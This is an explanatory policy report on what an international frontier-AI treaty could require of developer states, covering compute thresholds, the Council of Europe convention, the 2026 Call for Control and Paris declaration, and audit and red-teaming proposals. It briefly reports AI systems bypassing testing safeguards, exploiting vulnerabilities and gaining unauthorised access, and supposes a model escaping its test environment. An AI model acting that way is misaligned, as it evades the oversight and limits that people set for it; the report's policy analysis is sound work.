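# What an international AI treaty could require of the states that develop AI

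## What a treaty commitment is and which states it would bind

An international AI treaty would be an agreement, binding under international law, in which states promise one another to do or not do certain things concerning artificial intelligence. Most proposals deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their supporters are concerned about dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that people can no longer control. As of December 2026, no binding treaty on the safety of frontier AI appears to be in force, though there are proposals, declarations and a few early arrangements. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, a treaty on the related subject of AI and human rights, sets general duties and leaves the details for later.

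*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons why researchers want more than national regulation of AI companies. First, AI chips come from a global supply chain, so checking compliance takes cooperation across borders. Second, the harms also cross borders. Third, a state that regulates alone may fear losing ground to a rival that does not, which tempts both to neglect safety. This fear is probably the strongest reason, because it is the one that a credible promise from the rival could remove.

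### Promises between states, duties on companies

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that consent to it, whereas a declaration only announces shared aims. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could do serious harm and that they would cooperate on the risks. A government that ignored the declaration would lose some credit abroad but would break no law. To consent to a treaty, a government normally signs it and the state then ratifies it under its own constitution. Signature alone is usually not enough. A state is a party only if it has agreed to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties, but has never ratified it and so is not a party, although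 it accepts much of the text as customary law.

Treaties bind states, but private companies build most frontier AI, so a state has to meet its treaty commitments by regulating those companies. It has to pass a law, set up a licensing office or give an existing agency new powers, and then make the companies comply. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so it is in breach even if the reason is that its legislature never passed the necessary statute.

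Regulating AI developers would be harder for some countries than for others. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China dozens of companies build competitive models, and one of them, Meituan, is a food-delivery business that entered the field only in June 2026. The United States could cover most of its frontier by regulating a few companies, while China would have to monitor a large and changing group. Regulators could also act through the companies that own the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

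What a state owes also depends on whether it promised a result or an effort. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances imposes a duty of result. It limits how much each party may produce and consume, and a party that exceeds its limit is in breach however hard its government tried, even though chemical companies rather than ministries make the gases. A state that sponsors a private company to explore the deep seabed for minerals has a duty of effort. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that such a state need not guarantee that the company always follows the rules, but must do its utmost to ensure that it does, with adequate laws and the means to enforce them.

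In an AI treaty, a state could promise a result, such as "no company on our territory will train a model above this size", or an effort, such as "we will take appropriate measures to ensure that companies test their models". Governments will find a promise of effort easier to sign, but they will find it much harder to prove that another government has broken one.

### The developer states and the gap between them

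Developer states are those where companies build the most advanced models. The main ones are the United States and China. Other countries also have a part in the field, including Britain, where Google DeepMind began, and France, home of Mistral AI. But Epoch AI places the United States and China far ahead of the rest, and estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share understates what Chinese companies can use, because some rent computing power abroad.

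Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the measure used. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In May, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind.

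The gap looks narrower for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, with the best closed ones. It found that the leading open model, again GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, while open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

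The gap is wider on the hardest tasks than in these averages. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot AI's new model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

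In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is a Chinese model that, according to an American developer, matched in September the exploit-building ability of an American model held back from general release five months earlier. That example still shows a five-month American lead, and the committees were arguing for action against Chinese models.

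Some reports give the gap in percent, which makes it sound nearly closed. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. A small difference in test scores can still amount to half a year of development, because the percentage depends on how the test is scored. The gap in months matters more for a treaty because it indicates roughly how long the other side would take to draw level at its current pace if only the leader were limited.

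The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. For now, the gap between US and Chinese models is roughly four to eight months by 2026 measurements, which is close enough for each state to see the other as the one it has to bind.

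### Training compute

Anyone drafting a rule for dangerous models has to say which models it covers, preferably before a company has built them. Most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and a common rule of thumb gives the total:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The six comes from counting operations. For every token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 10¹¹ parameters (a hundred billion) and 10¹³ training tokens (ten trillion) thus needs

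C = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That model would fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", but above the thresholds in several treaty proposals, the lowest of which is 10²¹ FLOP.

Compute serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater danger. Scholefield and colleagues also point out that large-scale computing needs physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some chance of detecting it, measuring it and denying someone access to it. The alternatives are harder to measure, since there is no standard measure of training data quality and developers find it hard to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

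Training compute can be a badly misleading proxy for capability, though. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly ninety times the 4.0 × 10²⁴ used for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher on the Capabilities Index, 141.8 against 138.7. The margins of error overlap a little, so it is safest to treat the two models as about equally capable. The proxy also becomes less reliable over time as developers find better methods. The same DeepSeek model beat the original GPT-4 of March 2023 by 16 points with about a fifth of the compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap on training compute would not by itself stop progress, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained below the cap.

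A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, and so gain abilities with less compute than the stronger model's developer used. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that major Chinese developers did this with American models, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

The compute calculation itself is open to dispute because many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time, and Epoch AI puts its training at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 235 billion as N gives about 5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. The formula also omits the further training that developers add after the main run and the computing a model uses when it answers. Experts disagree on whether a legal threshold should count them. A treaty would have to specify its counting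 rule and revise the threshold often. Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions ranging from once a year to every couple of months. They treat compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and the evidence does not support giving it a larger role.

### Seven kinds of commitment and six questions

The promises that developer states could make fall into seven kinds.

| Kind | What a party would promise | Likely form of the duty |
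|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | To make its developers test models, secure them and manage their risks | Effort |
| Standards | To write an agreed technical specification into its own rules | Result |
| Warning | To tell other parties about dangerous incidents | Result |
| Non-proliferation | To keep chips, model weights or dangerous models from spreading | Effort, with some flat bans |
| Limits | To allow no AI development beyond an agreed line | Result |
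| Scientific assessment | To help a joint body settle what the risks are | Effort |
| Research | To pay for or carry out shared safety research | Result if the treaty names a sum, otherwise effort |

Earlier papers sorted the field differently. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions: a commission to build expert consensus, an organization to set standards and monitor them, a partnership to develop and share the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos identified seven institutional models in a literature review the same year. Scholefield and colleagues list five processes that an agreement would need: scientific consensus, standards, audits, verification and incentives. Verification and incentives are better seen as supports for a commitment than as commitments themselves,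 and this report returns to them later as questions to ask about any commitment.

There are six questions to ask about a treaty commitment: whom it binds, what it requires of them, above what threshold it applies, what evidence the other parties would use to judge compliance, what follows a breach, and how a party may leave.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an example of a full set of answers. It bound the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to cap their fleets of capital ships, defined as warships above 10,000 tons or with guns above eight inches. To show compliance, the parties notified one another about new ships. There were no inspectors, and the treaty set no penalty for cheating. A party could leave by giving two years' notice. Japan did so in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Finke finds it relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology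 that nobody had yet developed. One difference from AI is that these governments ordered their own warships and had no private developers to police.

The usual penalties for breaking a treaty are weak. A state may face sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto enforcement. Finke therefore assumes that great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations. Some researchers hope for a stronger arrangement, in which each party holds a key to the others' AI data centers and can shut them down by withholding it.

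A treaty's withdrawal terms need as much care as its obligations. Under the Vienna Convention, states generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also release a state, but only under narrow conditions. Finke suggests these might be met if an outsider were close to building more advanced AI than the parties. Many arms treaties include a clause that lets a party withdraw if it cites "extraordinary events". The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties still do not accept that it left.

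For a cap on training compute, Finke proposes a five-year first term and a right to withdraw at four months' notice. The notice period is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. If an outsider bought enough chips and began to build, a party could give notice and be free of the cap before the outsider's data center was running.

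## The Council of Europe convention and the 2026 call for a frontier AI treaty

The first treaty devoted to AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. One of its committees began studying whether such a treaty was feasible in 2019, and another took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. The resulting Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has been open to signatories since a ceremony in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Most of it concerns cases such as a welfare office refusing a claim because of an algorithm's recommendation. It is still relevant to frontier AI because it is the best evidence so far of how much binding regulation of AI governments will accept.

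### What the convention requires

The convention has 36 articles, and it mostly requires parties to make an effort rather than achieve specific results. Article 1 requires each party to adopt or keep laws and other measures that put the convention into practice. These measures may vary with the severity and likelihood of harm.

Article 16, on risk and impact management, comes closest to a frontier safety rule. A party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life cycle, include monitoring, and document the risks and the response to them. They must also require testing before a system's first release and again after any significant change, but only "where appropriate", which each party judges for itself. The article also requires a party to consider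 whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, though the party does not have to impose one.

Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the setting and the risk, including ways to recognise AI-generated content. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate a national body that checks compliance with the convention, and to give that body independence, powers, expertise and resources. A government that took this seriously would have a real regulator. But the convention doesn't provide for outside inspection, so other parties would have to rely on what the regulator chose to publish.

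The articles on remedies are more detailed. When the use of an AI system violates someone's human rights, Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies, to the extent that the party's other international obligations already require them. People affected must get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially shaped, and they must be able to complain to an authority. Under Article 15, parties should also seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. These provisions help a bank customer who was denied a loan because of a faulty algorithm, but they do little for a population at risk from a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because there is no victim with a decision to contest until the harm occurs.

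The convention's reporting requirements are light. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must tell the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members, what it has done to apply the convention. These updates cover legislation, and the reporting article does not require parties to report accidents or near misses. The conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and consider additions to the text, but it cannot order a party to do anything. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and a party can leave with about three months' notice.

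### The exemptions

For frontier AI, the gaps in the convention's coverage matter more than the duties it imposes. Article 3 applies the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it declares how it will do so. It can extend the convention's own duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Private companies build most frontier models, so the treaty's effect on them depends mostly on which option each party chooses. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that campaigns for ratification, has urged governments to commit to covering the private sector in full.

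Article 3 also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

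The treaty would therefore not cover a frontier model that a government built for its armed forces, and it probably would not cover one built for an intelligence service. If a state took over its leading AI company on security grounds, the company's work could fall outside the treaty just when other states had most reason to worry about it.

The research exemption matters more today, because developers may train a model and use it internally well before they sell access to it. Lawyers could argue over whether internal use makes a model "available for use". During that period, a thief could copy the weights, or the model could break out of its test environment. The exception for risky testing might bring some of these cases back under the convention, though it would be most useful after the harm had occurred. For example, a test in which a model breaks into a stranger's computer plausibly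 interferes with that person's rights.

### Signatures and entry into force

The signatories include the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay and several smaller European states. China has not signed. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It appears not to have met these conditions by mid-2026, nearly two years after the signing ceremony in Vilnius.

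Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has one general duty, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States signed the convention in the last months of the Biden administration, and the convention's entry into force would not change its legal position without ratification.

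### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two years later, a different group of governments addressed the dangers that the convention mostly leaves aside. On 21 September 2026, around the UN General Assembly in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories write that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

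They address companies first. Developers should adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks. The wording doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory, but a company cannot impose a legal duty on itself, so in practice governments would have to do so.

Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They should also make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.

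The signatories address their most ambitious request to the members of the United Nations, asking them to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The last function is unusual because governments would have to confer when a model reached a certain ability, even if none of them wanted to raise the matter. But the signatories name no threshold and do not say who would decide that a model had crossed one.

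The Call commits its signatories only to exploring the institution. A treaty would be one natural way to create it, but the words "treaty" and "binding" don't appear in the text. The Call is still often taken for a demand for a treaty. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, goes further than the text by writing that the Call seeks binding international oversight in place of corporate self-regulation.

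Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed at launch, according to the Finnish president's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were Finland, Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, the total was 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

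The United States and China were absent, as were Britain and France at launch. The governments that signed have little direct authority over the companies they most want to test, but they have some influence through their markets. American companies, for example, must already comply with the EU's AI Act for models they offer in Europe. This influence does not extend to models that a company never puts on sale, such as those it uses only for its own research.

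### From Singapore's idea to the Paris declaration

Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states "must explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. The suggestion came with no draft. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies with frontier models, but that rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and institutions to set the rules could still help. Garekar reports that the minister named two models for a new institution, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The choice would matter a great deal because the first coordinates technical standards and has no power to search anyone's premises, while the second sends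 inspectors into nuclear plants. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework for AI in a General Assembly speech.

After a leaders' meeting on 28 October, the next text came from Paris on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with a list of signatories: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six of those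 states and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

The company signatures are the main advance over the September appeal. Two of the three leading American frontier AI companies signed, but the third, Google, did not. Neither did Meta or any Chinese company or ministry. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Some of the promises are specific. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers a period that the Council of Europe convention mostly exempts as research. Governments commit to confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in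 a standard format and to create a public repository for such material.

Other commitments are worded more softly. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which a company could read as permission to go on as before. The signatories "recognize the value" of aligning their incident reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They commit to strict compliance with the safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The home authority for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is the American government, which did not sign anything in Paris.

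The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Both points are fair. The declaration also lacks a treaty's provisions on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal, and half of its signatories are companies, which cannot become parties to a treaty between states. Governments can explicitly rule out legal effect, as two of the Paris signatories did three days later in another document. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers shared work on model testing, computing and defence, and its final clause rules out any rights or obligations in international or domestic law.

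On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so a successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

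The UN summit's own document, as Xinhua describes it, is mainly an appeal for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, did say that participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, which is a generous description of the outcome.

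Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017. But none of the autumn's texts created a legal duty for states that build frontier AI.

### How a framework convention grows

Balakrishnan's idea is based on a method that diplomats have used for decades, most successfully to protect the ozone layer. In March 1985, states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties promised "appropriate measures" against human activities likely to damage the layer. They also agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information, but the convention did not limit any chemical. It created a conference of the parties that could adopt protocols, which are further treaties on particular problems. A state could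 join a protocol only if it had joined the convention, and it had to ratify each protocol separately.

Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments now had a much stronger reason to act and a forum to do it in. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised parties to freeze their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten more years. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with states that had not joined, so that a country could not profit by staying out.

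The Montreal Protocol also has an unusual rule for changing its limits. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both routes in London in 1990, when they replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, extended the controls to more substances and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified both the Vienna Convention and the protocol.

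An AI version could follow the same steps. The convention would state a general duty to manage the risks of frontier models and set up a conference and a secretariat. A first protocol might cover incident reports, and a second might require tests for models above a compute threshold. The adjustment rule would be especially useful for that threshold, which the parties would have to revise often. The Council of Europe convention has no comparable rule. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could keep an outdated provision in place.

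### The case for starting broad, and the charge against it

Supporters of a broad start can point out that governments agree on principles long before they agree on specific limits. The ozone convention had no limits because the negotiators could not settle on any in 1985. If they had insisted on limits, they would probably have had no convention and no standing conference when scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. AI may well produce a similar shock, and states that already had a secretariat, agreed definitions and a habit of reporting could respond faster than states starting from nothing. A broad text can also bring in countries without frontier companies, whose support a later protocol might need for inspections or trade rules.

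Critics reply that broad duties bind no one. A government that has promised "appropriate measures" can defend almost any policy as appropriate, and it gets credit for joining a treaty without changing what its companies do. The record of the climate treaties supports this argument. States adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and its 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries but not for China. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1992.

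The ozone and climate negotiations both began with similar broad conventions, so that start cannot explain why only the ozone effort succeeded. CFCs were easier to control because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, substitutes were within reach, and the United States, one of the largest producers, pushed for controls. Fossil fuels, by contrast, are used throughout the economy. Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that few companies make it, at least in the United States, but it has no safer substitute that does the same job, and the leading producer state opposes strict rules.

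A framework convention can also take years to produce its first limits. More than four years passed between the adoption of the ozone convention and the start of the first freeze on CFCs in July 1989, and that counts as quick. Four years before December 2026, ChatGPT had been available for only a few days. At the ozone convention's pace, the first limits under an AI convention would apply to models quite unlike those its negotiators had in mind. If governments choose this route, they would do better to negotiate the first protocol together with the convention and open both for signature on the same day. Incident reporting would be a sensible subject for that protocol, since the Call and the Paris declaration both already mention it.

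### The United States and binding rules

Better drafting would not bring in a developer state that refuses to take part. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". That position leaves room for information sharing and perhaps for voluntary tests, but it is hard to reconcile with mandatory testing under an international institution, let alone with a cap. Even a president who favoured a formal treaty would usually need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it. A president can conclude some international agreements without the Senate, but a successor can often withdraw from them just as easily.

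China may be no more willing to accept limits. According to Garekar, Balakrishnan said at the Asia Society in New York that China blames its century of humiliation on having missed the industrial revolution and has "absolutely no intention" of missing this one.

The other states could still go ahead with a treaty that, like the Montreal Protocol, binds no one until enough parties have joined. The Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. A similar clause for AI could count computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of it is in the United States and about 10% in China, so a two-thirds rule would require American ratification but not China's. To require both, the treaty could set the threshold above 90% or name the two states. Either version would protect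 the smaller parties from being bound while the leaders are not, but it would also let the United States keep the treaty from ever taking effect by declining to ratify.

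## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and required safety practices

The signatories of the Call for Control and the Paris declaration want developers to test frontier models, but they did not say who would judge the results or what should happen after a bad one. Scholefield and colleagues had already proposed an answer in March 2025, when they outlined a Conditional AI Safety Treaty at the end of their review of treaty proposals. It would let companies keep training larger models until a government institute found that one posed an unacceptable risk. The state would then have to stop that model's development. The proposal is an outline of about two pages, not a draft treaty, and has no clauses on entry into force or withdrawal.

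### What the treaty would require

Oversight would begin above a compute threshold that has not yet been specified. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. They could add other measures where compute alone would be misleading. The rules would ideally cover government projects as well as companies, and would include military models, which the Council of Europe convention leaves out. Scholefield and colleagues do not adopt the exception in several earlier proposals that would let a joint international laboratory build models nobody else may build.

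Every model above the threshold would need an audit that combines evaluations, which are set tests of what the model can do, with red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The institutes or other public bodies would do part of this work themselves while the model is still in development. They would also get more access than a customer, who can only type a prompt and read the answer. With full "white-box" access, testers can read the model's weights, watch its internal activity and retrain it. Testers need to know how easily retraining can remove the model's refusals, because someone who stole the model could retrain it too.

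The developer would also need a security audit and a governance audit. Security auditors check whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could steal the weights, source code or training data. Governance auditors examine the developer's risk assessments, emergency plans and safety culture, a nuclear industry term for the habit of putting safety ahead of other priorities. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff. Accredited private firms could do both audits, since other dangerous industries already use such audits and they involve fewer secrets than a test of the model.

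The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks stay below a set level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a level for reactors, which is that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody has a comparable figure for the risk that people lose control of a frontier model or that it helps someone make a weapon.

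Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to check who their customers are and report how much each one uses, "to the best of their ability".

The wording on the pause does not settle what happens when testers cannot tell whether a model's risk is unacceptable. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the state has to ensure a pause only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Testers would probably be unable to decide in many real cases, and negotiators would have to settle whether training continues in the meantime.

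### Where earlier proposals agree and disagree

Most of the proposals in the review, which all date from 2023 or later, set a compute threshold above which requirements apply to the model, its security and the company's management. Researchers also broadly agree that developers should not be the only ones to test their own models, because they have a commercial reason to miss problems.

The proposals differ widely on the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The lowest figure is roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, so it would cover many models that hardly anyone considers dangerous. Bilge would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used fourteen times that amount to train Grok 3, so a ban at that level would have to deal with models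 that companies have already built.

Researchers also disagree about whether governments should have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti assumes the burden will fall on governments, and therefore wants tests whose results policymakers could not dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do, ideally including an account of how the model reaches its conclusions. They concede that no developer can yet give such an account. The choice matters most when the evidence is poor, because developers could then go ahead with a model that nobody understands unless they had to prove it safe first.

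Other researchers doubt that states will ratify any such treaty soon, and events since 2025 have mostly supported this view. They would rather strengthen the existing voluntary codes and institutions.

### One model from plan to release

Suppose an American company plans a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters and 4 × 10¹³ training tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

C = 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

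If the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁵, the run is twelve times that. The company sends the American institute, CAISI, a training plan that includes this estimate. The treaty outline doesn't mention such a notice, but CAISI could hardly approve a testing schedule without one.

The company then rents 50,000 chips. The cloud provider checks the company's identity and logs its use of the chips, which gives the authorities a figure that doesn't come from the developer. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ per second, and the run takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. If the log shows the cluster busy for 140 days, the company either did a training run about twice as large as it declared or used the chips for other work, and CAISI can ask which. This check is much weaker for a company such as Google, which owns its data centers and would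 be reporting on itself.

Accredited auditors examine the company's security and governance and write a report on each. The outline does not say when these audits take place, but presumably they come before training starts, because a security audit after the run would be too late if someone had already copied the weights.

During the run, the company saves copies of the unfinished model, and CAISI tests one every three weeks. Its staff measure whether the model can find software flaws, help with a pathogen or work alone on long tasks. They also retrain a copy to see what it does without its refusals, and they write a report after each round of tests. If the second copy is far better at hacking than the first, CAISI can demand a safety case. The company must then list the hazards, describe how each could lead to harm, and show with evidence why its safeguards would prevent that.

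If CAISI is still not satisfied and finds the risk unacceptable, the US government must make the company stop training. No federal agency now appears to have that power under American law. If the company fixes the problem and CAISI accepts a revised safety case, training resumes, and the company releases the model after a last round of tests. The provisions concern development and do not require a separate licence for release or further testing afterwards, even though a company may later give the model new tools or train it further. A full draft ought to include both requirements.

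In this example, an American institute judges an American company. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so governments would have to recognise one another's results. China would have to trust CAISI to halt a leading American company, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese body to do the same in China. When the proposal appeared, China had no single official institute, and five institutions shared the work.

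### What companies have promised

Companies have already promised voluntary versions of several of these steps. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. This last commitment is close to the treaty's pause, except that each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it.

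Better evidence exists on how well sixteen companies kept an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. One was whether the company had outsiders red-team its models. A company got a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

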